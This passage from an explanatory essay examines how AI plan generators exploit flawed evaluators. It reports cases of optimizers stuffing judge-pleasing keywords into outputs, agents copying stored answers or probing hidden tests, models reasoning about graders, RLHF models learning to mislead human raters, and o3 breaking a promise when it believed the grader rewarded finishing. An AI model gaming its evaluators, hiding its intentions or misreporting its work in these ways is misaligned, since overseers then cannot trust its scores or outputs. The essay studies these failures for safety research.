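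Intent matters more for predicting what the generator will do next. A generator with a trained habit will repeat its favourite phrase to a new judge that gives no marks for it, and the habit then becomes easy to spot. A generator that works out what each judge rewards will change its approach, so a list of old exploits won't help the authority recognise the next one. (Whether planners should aim for good evaluations at all is a separate dispute.)

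### Search that happens on a flaw

*LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (Wahi, 2026) describes systems that rewrite their own prompts to score higher at contract review, compliance checks and code assessment. In an early prototype, a language model repeatedly rewrote the instructions of a judge that rated code from 1 to 5. The prototype kept whichever version produced ratings closest to the reference ratings.

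One rewrite replaced the entire scoring rubric with a placeholder. The judge then returned prose without any ratings, which the program could not parse, so it filled in a 3 for every rating. These 3s happened to be closer to the reference ratings than the original judge's scattered 4s and 5s. The average error fell from 0.96 to 0.92 points, so the program selected the placeholder version as the winner, and only a human audit caught the mistake.

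Nothing suggests that the rewriting model had any information about the default rating. The flaw lay in error-handling code that nobody had considered part of the evaluator. The robot planners that Tian and colleagues tested also had no information about their evaluator's flaws, and neither does the health authority's best-of-n. If the authority's software gave a middling score to any plan it could not read, an unreadable plan would win whenever all the readable ones scored lower.

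### Habits learned from scores

Early evidence for trained habits came from studying human evaluators. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (2024), Wen, Zhong and colleagues trained models to win human approval, then gave people a limited time to judge the models' answers to reading questions and their computer programs. Training made the models better at convincing people but no better at the tasks, although nobody had told them to mislead anyone. The rate at which people accepted wrong work rose by 24.1 percent for the reading questions and 18.3 percent for the programs. The researchers could check the answers and programs against known solutions, but a health authority has no known solution to check a plan against.

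Later studies found similar patterns with automated judges. The main evidence on plans is still Goel and colleagues' training run. It could not show whether the unnecessary detail in the later plans was an adversarial or an extremal effect.

The adaptation is clearer in one of Wahi's compliance systems. An agent had to find faulty contract clauses and explain what was wrong with them, and a language-model judge compared each explanation with a human reviewer's. A separate language model, the optimizer, rewrote the agent's prompt to raise the scores. The optimizer learned that the judge gave heavy weight to certain standard keywords, although nothing in the record of earlier rewrites had pointed to them. It then rewrote the prompt so that the agent wrapped every explanation in boilerplate full of those words. The share of explanations that passed rose from 23.1 to 80.0 percent, while the agent's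 precision in identifying defects did not change.

The case doesn't fit neatly into one grade, because the optimizer seems to have inferred what the judge scored highly, while the agent that wrote the explanations was only following its prompt. The habit was stored in a prompt, so a reviewer could read and delete it, which is much harder with a habit stored in a network's weights. But an exploit in a shared prompt still affects every later output.

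The 80 percent may also be less inflated than it looks. Wahi reports that the same kind of judge had failed a correct explanation because it lacked a standard phrase, so the judge may also have wrongly rejected some good explanations in the original 23.1 percent result. The boilerplate did not improve the agent's work, but it could have led the judge to pass good explanations that it would otherwise have rejected.

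In another case, a software bug had labelled some faulty contracts in the data as compliant, so an agent lost marks when it correctly flagged missing tax clauses. The optimizer responded by deleting the tax rules from the agent's prompt. This hardly looks like manipulation, but the output depended on the evaluator's mistake, as it did with the keywords.

The people who tune a judge can overfit it too. Wahi tuned a judge of code quality on 15 software directories until it matched the reference rating exactly on 80 percent of them. Agreement was only 51.9 percent across all 54 directories, which suggests that the tuning fit the judge to those 15 rather than to code quality in general.

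But the source of the labels changed along with the directories. Senior engineers scored only 15 of the 54. A language model labelled the other 39, after being tuned until it came within 0.3 points of the engineers on average. If the tuning set was the 15 that the engineers scored, as seems likely, the judge matched 12 of 15 human ratings and 16 of 39 model-made ones. The drop in agreement could come from overfitting, differences between the engineers' labels and the model's, or both, so it doesn't show how well the judge would agree with people on new code.

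Wahi's evidence is also limited because the tests used a single family of models, most suites had fewer than 20 cases, and each pass rate comes from one run. The systems are private, so other researchers can't repeat the work. These cases are good evidence that such exploits occur in practice, but they don't reliably show how often.

### Models that reason about their graders

Many language models write out their reasoning, called a *chain of thought*, before they answer. In the OpenAI post *Metagaming Matters for Training, Evaluation, and Oversight* (2026), Schoen and Nitishinskaya examined this reasoning in intermediate versions of the company's o3 model, from a stretch of training aimed purely at capability, before any safety training. They use "metagaming" to mean reasoning about scoring or supervision that lies outside the task's scenario.

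Metagaming became more common as training went on, both in tests of alignment (whether a model behaves as its developers intend) and in difficult engineering tasks. The model's reasoning mentioned hidden tests that might run after it submitted its work. In a scenario about falsified logs, its reasoning mentioned that another language model might grade its answer for believability and that the scoring might look for keywords. Explicit remarks that a task looked like an alignment test rose from 2 to 20.6 percent of samples in the alignment tests and stayed at zero in the engineering tasks. Longer reasoning doesn't explain the trend, because metagaming also rose in the log scenario, where the length of the reasoning hardly changed.

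A model can think about its grader without exploiting it. OpenAI says that metagaming is not harmful in itself, and the rate of successful reward hacking in training stayed very low. In a test where the model could give a safety board false copies of its private answers, reasoning about oversight became more common but the rate of misbehaviour ended close to its starting level. *Models May Behave Differently in Graded Episodes*, a critical forum post, re-examines the published transcripts and questions OpenAI's interpretation of them. The transcripts are often garbled and so are easy to overinterpret. OpenAI itself concedes that researchers can't simply read the reason for a bad action from the chain of thought.

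The absence of written reasoning about oversight doesn't prove much either. Between the end of capability training and release, metagaming in the log scenario fell from 54.9 to 2.7 percent of samples, and misbehaviour fell from 95.2 to 0.7 percent. OpenAI could not yet tell whether the model had learned to behave well for better reasons or had stopped writing down its thoughts about oversight. In an impossible coding task, metagaming fell only from 62.1 to 58.3 percent.

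Better evidence comes from changing what a model believes about its grader and watching what it does. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, did this with two copies of the same model. They trained one copy on thousands of invented memos, articles and style guides according to which the grader prefers one coding style, such as single quotation marks, and users prefer the opposite. The other copy got documents with the preferences reversed. The researchers then gave both copies ordinary coding tasks and calculated

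gap = R(grader prefers single, users prefer double) − R(grader prefers double, users prefer single)

where R is the rate at which a copy used single quotation marks. A positive gap means that the model sides with the grader. The experiment resembles the exchange of judges in the hospital example, except that only the model's belief about the judge changes.

The documents need to give the grader and the users opposing preferences. In preliminary runs, the documents described only one party's taste and models inferred that everyone else shared it, so a model that followed the grader might have been trying to please users. The prompt doesn't state the grader's taste because models can recognise such a statement as a test, as GPT-5.5 did in one transcript before choosing the users' style.

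To check the method, Højmark and colleagues trained three models, each to please a known party: the grader, users or OpenAI's leadership. The method identified the right party on most tests. It did worst on the model trained to please users, which leaned slightly towards the grader on three of the four tests. They blame that model's training, which is plausible because the model they started from already favoured the grader.

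They then applied the method to four versions of o3 from successive stages of capability training. Across 14 coding evaluations, the grader's average influence on the model grew relative to that of every other party, while the gaps between users, leadership and European law (included as a control) changed comparatively little. The growth was clear on two of the four main evaluations and inconsistent on the other two.

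In another experiment, on honesty, the model had to promise a supervisor not to use a certain tool, and then found that it needed the tool to finish its coding task. The documents described either a grader that rewards finishing the task and leaders who want honesty, or a grader that rewards honesty and leaders who want the task finished.

| Version of o3 | Broke the promise, believing the grader rewards finishing | Broke the promise, believing the grader rewards honesty |
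|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40% | 24% |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% |

Believing that the grader rewards finishing rather than honesty doubled the odds of a broken promise for the early version and multiplied them by nearly 70 for the late one. But the late version broke its promise about as often before reading any documents as it did when it believed the grader rewards finishing. The documents therefore made a model that usually broke its promise keep it when it believed the grader rewards honesty, rather than making an honest model dishonest. The model's behaviour still depended on its belief about the grader, so its good behaviour in a test may last only as long as that belief does.

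Trained habits and reasoning about the grader appear to be connected. Højmark and colleagues tested versions of two open models that other researchers had trained to cheat on coding tests. The grader's average effect on a coding-style choice rose from 33 to 86 percentage points in gpt-oss-120b and from 2 to 15 in Kimi K2.5. Learning to cheat on tests had made the models generally more responsive to what they believed a grader wanted.

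Some of this may happen without appearing in the chain of thought. Højmark and colleagues cite Anthropic's finding that a monitor of Claude Opus 4.8's internal activity detected signs of grader awareness in about 5 percent of sampled training episodes, even where the prompt didn't mention grading and the model never brought it up. Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* describes a way to turn a model's internal activity into readable text. In one case where Claude Mythos Preview had cheated on a training task, the text was about how to avoid detection. This is a single case, and its interpretation depends on how accurately the text reflects the model's internal activity.

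All of these results come from code, agent runs and test scenarios, and none from a model writing a plan for an evaluator to score. Højmark and colleagues chose coding partly because it offers clear signs of what a grader checks, such as a set of tests that must pass, and they limit their claims to the tasks they tested. A request for a hospital plan may lack such signs and so prompt less reasoning about a grader, but an authority supplies one if it writes "we will score your plan against a rubric" in its prompt.

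### Keeping the evaluator secret

If exploiting an evaluator requires information about it, the obvious defence is to withhold that information, as Garrabrant suggests, much as an employer might not tell employees which metrics it uses to assess them. He argues for this defence but doesn't test it experimentally, and several of the results above suggest that it protects the evaluator only partially.

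Hiding the rubric does not prevent blind search from exploiting its flaws. Best-of-n sampling generates plans without using the rubric and keeps the one that scores highest, so it finds a flaw in a hidden rubric as easily as in a published one.

Scores also reveal the rubric. Suppose the favoured phrase adds half a point to a plan and the judge's random error has a standard deviation of one point. Anyone who can submit plans could submit 32, each with and without the phrase, and compare the averages. The expected difference would be twice its standard error, so 64 scores are often enough to detect one hidden preference. Training supplies many thousands of scores. Even a few rejections can help a generator learn what its evaluator rewards. Wahi's own safeguard is a reviewing model that returns a poor rewrite with its objections, up to three times. He acknowledges that a version accepted on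 the third attempt may be better or may only be better tailored to the reviewer.

A capable model can also guess what its evaluator rewards. Language-model judges tend to reward the same features, such as length and confident structure, so a generator built from a similar model can write for them without a leak. The o3 versions speculated about hidden tests and keyword scoring without seeing either. If such guesses are wrong, the model is still writing for a grader it has imagined, even though the real criteria stayed secret. A plan padded with keywords is no better for patients when the real judge ignores them than when it rewards them.

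Agents with tools can investigate how they are scored. Højmark and colleagues report that versions of o3 searched for the grader or read it in up to a third of samples on tests designed to reveal such behaviour. They also cite a finding by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, that OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol used its intermediate submissions to extract information about hidden tests. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into the AI company Hugging Face during a cybersecurity evaluation. METR reported in August that the agents seemed to be trying to learn how the scorer worked more than to get the answers.

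In Wahi's early contract tests, agents found stored answers in their workspace and copied them. They passed all 47 cases, while the same system in a sealed environment passed 68.1 percent. The cheating was discovered because the agents gave the expected answer to one case even though no honest reading of the contract could produce it. Sealing the workspace completely prevents this copying. A generator without tools can't search a workspace for answers, so the health authority faces less risk of this than a company that tests software agents.

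Secrecy also has a drawback, because the generator needs the authority's requirements to produce suitable plans. The written rules for Wahi's optimizer allowed up to three new examples per rewrite, but a separate automatic check rejected any rewrite with more than one. Two of the rejections he recorded were for rewrites that followed the written rules but exceeded this undisclosed limit. If the authority hid its requirement for a staffing budget, it would get fewer plans with staffing budgets and learn little about exploitation. It makes more sense to publish the requirements and hide how the evaluator checks them.

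A held-out evaluator is the most reliable way to keep part of the scoring secret from a plan generator. Wahi set aside part of each larger suite before optimization began and took only an overall pass rate from it, never the details of a failure. On his largest suite, the pass rate rose by 11.1 percentage points on the 81 cases that the optimizer could learn from and by 10.5 points on the 19 held-out cases. He thinks the match is unlikely to be a coincidence. But a rise of 10.5 points on 19 cases is only two cases, and he reports that a rerun with no changes typically moved a result by up to one case. The authority would need a much larger hidden set, and it would have to resist using that set to discard plans.

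## The dispute over planners that aim for high evaluations

The experiments on o3 showed that training can unintentionally make a model respond to what it believes a grader wants. Some proposals for aligning AI would deliberately make a planner seek its evaluator's approval. Alex Turner, an alignment researcher, argued against these proposals in a 2022 forum post, *Don't align agents to evaluations of plans*, which led to a long dispute in the comments.

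The post describes a plan generator, called the "actor", and an evaluator, called the "grader". Suppose developers want diamonds and train the actor to find plans that the grader predicts will produce a lot of them. If the training succeeds completely, the actor aims for high grades. Making diamonds is one way to earn a high grade, but a plan that tricks the grader into giving an enormous grade would score higher. Turner calls this *grader-optimization*, meaning that the grader's output is the main or only thing the actor tries to increase. It doesn't require tampering with any machine. For example, the grade could be the rating Albert Einstein would give a plan after thinking about it, and the actor could look for plans that would fool him.

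Charles Foster, who defended much of Turner's position in the comments, gives "aim" a fairly concrete meaning by asking which facts an agent's choices depend on. A video-game agent might learn to head for a coin, or for the right-hand end of the level, where the coin happens to be. Its behaviour looks the same either way until someone moves the coin. Similarly, a planner that aims for diamonds and one that aims for high grades may write identical plans until one of them finds a plan that the grader overrates.

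Turner denies that aiming for high evaluations is a small error in an AI's goal. He imagines two people obsessed with diamonds, one preferring pink and the other white. If they became superintelligent, he expects both would make diamonds, whereas an AI that aimed for high evaluations of diamond production would not. Among the four effects, this problem is adversarial Goodhart. Turner accepts that "Goodhart" may describe it accurately, but thinks the label hides the difference between having a slightly different goal and aiming for high evaluations.

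### Valuing the work or valuing the rating

The alternative is an agent that values the thing itself. Turner's example is a mother whose son has been misbehaving at school. She could make him care about doing whatever she would rate as hard work, or about working hard. Only a child with the first aim has a reason to study her blind spots, but a child who cares about working hard still judges his options. In Turner's story, this child hears his friends talking about a video game, predicts that he will daydream about it in his maths class, and finds an excuse to walk away. He picks a plan that he would rate highly, but he uses the rating as a means of getting his work done.

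This child can still make terrible mistakes. A commenter suggested that the child might read some popular neuroscience, ask a friend to operate on his brain to make him more hardworking, and die. Turner agreed that this could happen. He claims only that the child isn't looking for plans he would overrate and would want to avoid them.

Foster made the distinction more precise by dividing the grader into two parts, one that predicts a plan's outcome and one that scores the predicted outcome. Call the second part f. The scoring error then splits in two:

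U − V = [f(predicted outcome) − f(actual outcome)] + [f(actual outcome) − V]

Suppose f gives the health authority's plans one point for each minute they cut from the recorded wait. The evaluator predicts that a plan will cut 40 minutes. The plan actually cuts 25 minutes from the recorded wait, and patients see a doctor only 5 minutes sooner, which is worth 5 points. Of the 35-point error, 15 points come from a bad forecast and 20 from scoring the recorded wait instead of how much sooner patients see a doctor.

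A planner that wants a high score gains from both errors, while one that wants shorter recorded waits has a reason to correct the forecast, because its plan fails by its own standard if those waits don't get shorter. But it has no reason to remove the other 20 points. Turner's argument therefore holds for errors of prediction, but an agent with its own values is safe from errors about what is worth wanting only if those values are right.

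### Whether instilling values is any easier

Rohin Shah, another alignment researcher, based his main objection on that second kind of error. He agreed that an agent with good values would escape Turner's problem, but asked how anyone would produce one. The mother might instead get a child who values challenging work, takes harder and harder courses and gets worse and worse grades. Developers who want an agent to value diamonds could make the same kind of mistake. If the agent puts a picture of diamonds in front of a camera and they reward it because the picture looks real, it may learn to value pictures. If they reward thoughts about pretty, transparent rocks, it may eventually fill the universe with quartz.

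Turner replied that values do not have to be perfect. He belongs to the shard theory school of thought, which treats values as many separate influences on decisions, each active in certain situations. If he had a value that took over all his decisions when he saw a particular QR code and otherwise did nothing, he wrote, his life would probably turn out much the same. In a follow-up post of 29 November 2022, he gave the example of a kind man who becomes abusive only in one holiday home. If the man knows this about himself, he can stay away from the house.

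Turner also concluded from this that alignment does not require a grader that judges every possible plan correctly. In *Inner and outer alignment decompose one hard problem into two extremely hard problems* (December 2022), he called such robust grading "unnecessary, extremely hard, and unnatural". An agent that values diamonds uses its values to search for plans, so on this view no part of it searches for plans that exploit those values.

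Turner's examples describe an agent with roughly the right values and a defect that rarely matters, whereas Shah's describe one that competently pursues the wrong values everywhere. A hospital planner that cares about prompt treatment but forgets it on public holidays would do limited damage, but one that cares about short recorded waits would change the clock in every hospital. Turner's examples are good evidence that values can tolerate some faults, but they don't address how to avoid the kind Shah described.

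### A grader for training and a grader for planning

Foster suspected that the two sides were answering different questions: how the finished agent should think, and how developers can get it to think that way. Turner's post deals with the first question and explicitly leaves out graders that only supply rewards during training. Such rewards shape an agent, but the agent doesn't have to aim for them afterwards. Foster's example is an agent that learned to do a backflip from human feedback. People's judgements shaped the movement, but the trained agent does the backflip without trying to work out what they would say about it.

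Shah thought that a fair comparison had to cover both questions. One commenter put the case for Turner as a sum. Giving an agent a goal of its own has one difficulty, and grader-optimization adds another:

direct goal: d(instilling)

grader-optimization: d(instilling) + d(evaluating)

Shah replied that the second term is close to zero once developers have dealt with the first. To instill the right values, they have to judge the agent's plans accurately in training, or they will reward the wrong ones. If they can do that, they already have a robust grader. He acknowledged that this argument was loose, because evaluation that is 80 percent solved might be good enough for training, while a planner that searches for the grader's mistakes might need more than 99 percent.

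That reservation matters a great deal because the same evaluator could be good enough for teaching and useless for planning. The earlier evaluator misreads one plan in a thousand and gives it an enormous score. If developers use it to mark a random sample of plans, 99.9 percent of the marks are sound. If a planner uses it to choose the best of ten thousand plans, a misread one wins almost every time. Shah's second term can therefore be large even after developers have solved the first problem well enough to instill decent values.

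But training is also a form of selection. In the earlier example, a phrase that the judge favoured went from one plan in a thousand to about half of all plans in 17 rounds. Using the grader only in training therefore gives less protection the longer the training lasts, unless the grader's mistakes have no pattern the generator can learn. Turner's distinction between the two uses is sound, but it doesn't make training with a flawed grader safe.

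Best-of-n selection is different because the generator doesn't aim for a high score and the health authority chooses the plan. Turner separately opposes picking the top-scoring plan out of all possible plans, which selects for the grader's largest errors whatever the planner's motives. His remedy for grader-optimization would not help with this, because even if the generator cared about patients, the authority could still pick the generator's most overrated plan.

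### Fewer plans and better graders

A person who thinks of a few plans and picks the one that feels best is not a grader-optimizer in Turner's sense. In an earlier post on the same argument, he said he expected to overrate the plans he considers by only fairly small amounts, and he added in a comment that he usually considers at most three. Shah answered that generating only two or three plans does not by itself make planning safer, because something must have selected those plans from all the others.

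For example, a set of three plans has a 0.3 percent chance of including the favoured phrase before training and an 88 percent chance once half of all plans contain it. Shah thought that limiting an agent to plans similar to ones people had already tried would meaningfully improve safety for a while, but that people would eventually want novel plans. He was less impressed by the idea of drawing plans from a safe subset, since nobody had said what the subset was or why the agent would stay inside it. He also suspected that an agent isn't very capable if nothing selects its plans strongly.

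Turner was about 95 percent confident that nobody would train a grader secure against an actor of equal intelligence, and about 90 percent confident even if the grader was reasonably smarter. These figures are his subjective judgement. Shah objected that a grader only has to be robust enough that the particular actor it faces can't find and exploit its mistakes. For any actor that can't search the whole space of plans, this is a much weaker requirement than being right about every plan, and Turner's case against graders is correspondingly weaker.

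Another reader thought that the argument applied only to simple graders that never change and face an enormous range of plans. A more complicated grader could learn as the plans became more ambitious and mark down those that seemed suspicious. Shah also wanted graders to see more than the finished plan. Someone who reads only an instruction to make a DNA sequence and release it in a pond can't tell what it is for, but the reasoning behind the instruction might reveal its purpose. He added that a good grader would reject any plan to look for errors in the grader.

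These improvements make a grader harder to fool, but the actor's aim stays the same. Turner advised changing what the actor aims for instead of adding more graders or cleverer ones. His advice is less persuasive because he had no reliable way to follow it. One commenter pointed out that his argument also seems to apply to some harmless cases. For example, a grader could give full marks to one exact way of sitting on a chair and chewing gum, and zero to everything else. An actor that maximized this grade would just sit and chew gum in that way. Turner conceded the point and narrowed his claim to plans that people could not have specified themselves. The narrower claim still applies to the health authority whenever it asks for ideas it hasn't thought of.

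Other critics thought that planning was too useful to give up. They argued that if searching for high-scoring plans works well, some developers will do it, so researchers have to find a way to make it safe. Wei Dai added that an AI that searched less thoroughly could lose out to a competitor. Turner replied that he objected to a particular aim, not to planning itself. He also thought that an exhaustive search would waste effort, because the agent would have to defend its own judgement against every misleading plan it generated. This is plausible for a search over all plans, but when choosing among a hundred, a few more candidates may well be worth the effort of checking.

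Wei Dai also compared the problem to charitable funding. Funders know that applicants want their money, so they scrutinise proposals more carefully rather than giving up on evaluation. Turner agreed that funders should do this, since they can't choose applicants' motives, but argued that someone designing the applicants from scratch would be foolish to make them care only about the funder's opinion. A health authority that buys a finished generator is closer to the funder, while the company that trains the generator is closer to the designer.

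### The charge of working at cross-purposes

Turner also argued that grader-optimization is a wasteful design, because one part of the system tries to trick the grader while the grader tries not to be tricked. He quoted a principle that nobody should build a computation that is trying to hurt them, and a comparison to a toaster with a tiny refrigerator inside to cool the toast. Foster suggested that even an agent with bad goals would abandon grader-optimization, because it works against the agent's interests.

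This stronger version fails. Turner had described a man, Bill, who wants only to believe that he has diamonds and studies neuroscience to deceive himself better. Shah asked what was wrong with that from Bill's point of view. Bill's aim is coherent, and it conflicts only with the aim of someone who wanted him to get real diamonds. Foster conceded that he had claimed too much, since an agent that simply aims for high grades has no standard by which its grader is mistaken. The weaker version still holds, because the developers do have such a standard and would have to defend their grader against their own planner. But they would also have to defend themselves against an agent to which they had given the wrong values.

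Foster and Shah were closer to agreement by the end of their exchange. Foster accepted that it wasn't obvious which design was better, though he still preferred agents with values of their own. He argued that if developers could read an agent's reasoning well enough to catch a grader-optimizer cheating, they could use the same ability to give it the right aims instead. Otherwise they would depend on a restraint that the agent had no wish to preserve. Shah leaned the other way because people often don't know what they want. An evaluator that can't decide between diamonds and sapphires can give its highest grade to a plan that helps it decide, whereas developers who instill a value have to choose beforehand what to reward.

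Some of the disagreement was about words. In December 2022 Turner clarified that he did not mean all planning that includes a grader. In a later exchange, the critic who had defended complicated graders distinguished people who do what feels like a good idea from people whose goal is to have that feeling, and Turner found nothing to disagree with. He had presented his argument as deeply important in 2022, but when he later reread the post he called it a medium-sized insight that might eventually apply to language models trained or prompted to act as agents.

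Neither side expected ordinary training to produce many grader-optimizers. Shah thought it likely that most systems in the near to medium term would have direct goals, and Turner thought that grader-optimizers would not appear. The o3 results make both predictions seem less certain. But those experiments measured how strongly a model's beliefs about a grader affect its choices, and that effect can be strong even if high grades are not the model's main aim.

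## What happened when scored research ideas were carried out

In *The Ideation–Execution Gap*, Si, Hashimoto and Yang (2025) had researchers turn written ideas into finished projects, then compared reviewers' scores for each idea with other reviewers' scores for the result. The study therefore has both a score from before the work and a measure of the outcome for the same plans, whereas Goel and colleagues' experts judged research plans that nobody carried out.

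### Forty-three finished projects

The ideas were proposals for new ways of prompting a language model, for example to reduce bias or write better code. A language model had written 24 of them, and researchers in natural language processing (NLP) had written 19. Each of the 43 participants named preferred topics and received a random idea from those topics, without knowing who or what had written it. They spent 103 hours on average and handed in code and a four-page paper. They could change experimental details, such as the choice of dataset, but not the proposed method. Then 58 reviewers, who also didn't know the source of the ideas, wrote 181 reviews.

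| Average score out of 10 | AI ideas, before | AI ideas, after | Human ideas, before | Human ideas, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Novelty | 5.78 | 4.73 | 4.91 | 4.90 |
| Excitement | 5.65 | 3.90 | 4.40 | 4.48 |
| Effectiveness | 6.00 | 4.13 | 4.83 | 4.78 |
| Overall | 5.38 | 3.41 | 4.60 | 3.97 |

The overall score fell by 1.98 points for the AI ideas and by 0.63 for the human ones. A difference this large would rarely arise by chance (p = 0.004). Scores for the AI ideas also fell significantly more on the other three measures.

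The study shows that the AI ideas lost their lead, but it is weaker evidence that they ended up worse than the human ideas. Their final scores were lower on every measure, but none of the differences is significant when each idea counts once. When each review counts separately, the human ideas' lead is significant on every measure except novelty, but four or five reviews of the same project are not independent evidence about AI ideas in general.

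The initial scores were also poor at ranking ideas within each group. The correlation between overall scores before and after the ideas were carried out was −0.09 for the AI ideas and 0.16 for the human ones. For excitement scores among the AI ideas, it was −0.32. With only 24 AI ideas, a rough 95 percent confidence interval around −0.09 runs from −0.48 to 0.32, so the reviewers may have had a modest ability to predict which of them would score well once carried out.

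The "after" scores are still opinions, although they come from people who had seen the results. The study covers only prompting research, which needs little computing power, so ideas that require large training runs or new data might turn out differently.

### Telling the effects apart

Four tests can help to separate the four Goodhart effects.

| Test | Effect | Result that would point to it |
|---|---|---|
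| A fresh evaluator rescores the selected plans | Regressional | Their scores fall back towards the average |
| Compare how well scores predict outcomes for ordinary and unusual plans | Extremal | Unusual plans turn out worse than ordinary ones with the same score |
| Change one feature of a plan and hold the rest | Causal | The score or indicator improves but the outcome does not |
| Vary what the generator knows about the evaluator | Adversarial | Knowing more raises scores by more than it raises outcomes |

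Rescoring takes the least work of these because nobody has to carry out the plans, but it works only if the new evaluator makes different mistakes from the first. When comparing ordinary and unusual plans, the health authority should match them by score. A correlation shrinks whenever scores cover a narrow range, so a low correlation among unusual plans could just mean they all scored about the same.

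The authority could test a single feature, such as a greeter at the door, by trying the plan with it in some hospitals and without it in others. Removing the greeter from the text and rescoring it would show only whether the evaluator rewards the feature, not whether patients benefit. A test that varies what the generator knows would also need to measure outcomes, because that knowledge may improve its plans.

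### How much luck in the selection could explain

The ideas and their "before" scores came from an earlier study by Si, Yang and Hashimoto (2024), *Can LLMs Generate Novel Research Ideas?* For each topic, a language model wrote 4,000 short ideas, but only about 200 remained after the researchers removed near-duplicates. Claude 3.5 Sonnet then ranked proposals by comparing them in pairs over five rounds, with one point for each win.

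The ranker's top picks made up one set of 49 AI ideas. The paper's first author picked a second set of 49 by hand, and 17 ideas appeared in both. Human reviewers scored both sets along with 49 ideas written by people. The hand-picked ideas had an average overall score of 5.32, and the ranker's picks averaged 4.83. The AI ideas that researchers later carried out had averaged 5.38, so they probably included many of the hand-picked ones.

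Picking a few ideas from hundreds invites regressional Goodhart, but here the reviewers had already rescored the ranker's picks. In the earlier example with equal spreads of value and error, the best of a hundred plans scores 3.55 and is worth 1.77. A second evaluator with independent errors would give it 1.77 on average, so carrying it out would bring no further disappointment. If the two evaluators' errors have a covariance of c, the second one overrates a plan that the first scored U by an average of

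c (U − μ) / Var(U)

where μ is the average score. With c = 0.5 in the same example, the second evaluator gives the winner 2.66, which is 0.89 too high. Luck in the ranking can therefore explain the fall in the study only to the extent that the ranker and the reviewers shared errors.

The ranker and the reviewers seem to have agreed very little. When Si and colleagues tested how well the ranker could tell the reviewers' top quarter of ideas from the bottom quarter, it was right 53.3 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent for guessing. Such low agreement leaves little room for large shared errors, although agreement might have been higher across the whole pool, which included weaker ideas. Shared errors are more plausible for the hand-picked set, because an NLP researcher chose ideas that other NLP researchers would review.

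Luck could also have affected which ideas participants received. The AI ideas they carried out had averaged 6.00 for expected effectiveness, compared with 5.48 for all the ranker's picks and 5.57 for all the hand-picked ideas. If generous reviews explained this entire lead, they would account for about half a point of the 1.88-point fall in effectiveness.

Noise is a better explanation for the weak correlations. When Si and colleagues split the reviewers in two, one half could tell the other half's top quarter of ideas from its bottom quarter only 56.1 percent of the time, so a single idea's score is unreliable. But disagreements between reviewers mostly cancel out in an average over 24 ideas, so the large fall in the average score suggests that the reviewers consistently overrated the AI ideas.

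### Why reviewers overrated the AI ideas

Si and colleagues first checked whether the participants had damaged the ideas while carrying them out. They counted an average of 3.1 changes to each AI idea and 2.9 to each human one, all to experimental details. Reviewers also rated the AI and human projects almost equally for faithfulness to the original idea (6.42 and 6.48 out of 10) and for code quality.

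To save time and money, participants replaced human raters with automatic evaluation in six projects, all based on AI ideas. The language model had often proposed hiring experts or native speakers to rate a method's output. One of the six proposals had earned high marks for excitement partly because of its planned study with native speakers, and a reviewer of the finished project criticised the lack of human evaluation. But without those six projects, the AI ideas' overall score still falls by 2.01 points, so the substitution explains almost none of the gap.

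The six ideas differ from the rest in many other ways, so this comparison can't isolate the effect of the promised human study. A proper test would give reviewers the same proposal with and without it, and then carry out both versions. The ideation study did control for writing style by having a language model rewrite every proposal in the same format. In a small check, experts who tried to tell the AI ideas from the human ones were right only half the time. But the AI ideas were longer, averaging 1,186 words against 902, and the extra detail may have impressed reviewers.

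Si and colleagues favour the explanation that reviewers consider more factors when they can see results. Reviewers who saw only the proposals often assumed that the experiments would succeed. One wrote that an idea would be exciting enough to publish if the experiments showed large improvements. Nearly all the reviewers who saw the completed work discussed how well the method had performed. They also noticed missing comparisons and heavy computing requirements that reviewers of the proposals had almost entirely overlooked.

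This is convincing as far as it goes, but reviewers could also see the results of the human ideas, whose scores for excitement and effectiveness hardly changed. The AI ideas must have had more problems that were invisible on paper. One possibility is that they were riskier. Suppose an idea deserves a score of a if it works and b if it doesn't, and it works with probability p. A reviewer who assumes success gives it a, which is too high on average by

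a − [pa + (1 − p)b] = (1 − p)(a − b)

Suppose an idea deserves a 7 if it works and a 3 if it doesn't, and reviewers score it as though it will work. On average, they will overrate an idea with a 25 percent chance of working by 3 points, and one with a 75 percent chance by 1 point. The reviews in the ideation study partly fit this pattern. One reviewer wrote that a human idea wouldn't be groundbreaking but would probably work.

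If the riskier ideas were also the less familiar ones, this would be a case of extremal Goodhart, but the data aren't enough to tell. Scores from before and after the ideas were carried out were less correlated for AI ideas than for human ones, but the difference could easily be due to chance, and authorship is a poor measure of how unusual an idea is. Comparing more and less familiar ideas that had received the same score would be more informative, though 43 projects are probably too few.

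The AI ideas also lost 1.05 points for novelty, even though the participants had not changed the proposed methods. The proposals may have made ordinary methods look original. Disappointing results may also have lowered reviewers' opinions of other aspects of the projects, since projects that lost more points for effectiveness tended to lose more for novelty too (a correlation of 0.43).

The study did not vary what the language model knew about its reviewers, so it provides no direct evidence of adversarial Goodhart. The model might still have learned what impresses readers from its earlier training on human approval. A simple follow-up would show the model the review form for only half of its ideas. If those ideas scored higher than the others as proposals but did no better once carried out, the model would be tailoring its ideas to the form.

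### Predicting which idea will work

The reviewers had to score each idea out of 10, which is hard to do consistently. In *Predicting Empirical AI Research Outcomes with Language Models*, Wen, Si and colleagues (2025) gave experts and language models the easier task of predicting which of two ideas for the same goal would do better on a set of benchmarks. The ideas and results came from published conference papers.

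On 45 pairs of research ideas, experts did no better than chance. Five NLP researchers together spent over 45 minutes on each pair, and their majority vote was right 48.9 percent of the time. A version of GPT-4.1 that was trained on 6,000 earlier pairs and could look up older papers was right on 64.4 percent of the same pairs, and on 77 percent of the full test set of 1,585 pairs.

Without that training, leading models of the time did no better than guessing. But their scores may slightly understate their ability, because Wen and colleagues showed the models each pair in both orders and counted inconsistent answers as wrong, a rule they did not apply to the experts.

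These percentages can be converted into shrinkage factors. If score and value are both normally distributed with a correlation of ρ, the higher-scoring of two random plans is the better one with probability

1/2 + arcsin(ρ)/π

An accuracy of 77 percent then corresponds to a correlation of 0.75, and one of 64 percent to about 0.43. If the errors are independent, the shrinkage factor is the square of the correlation, or about 0.56 and 0.18. An authority using the less accurate evaluator should expect less than a fifth of the winner's scored lead to be real. These estimates are rough because the pairs came from comparisons within papers, not from random draws.

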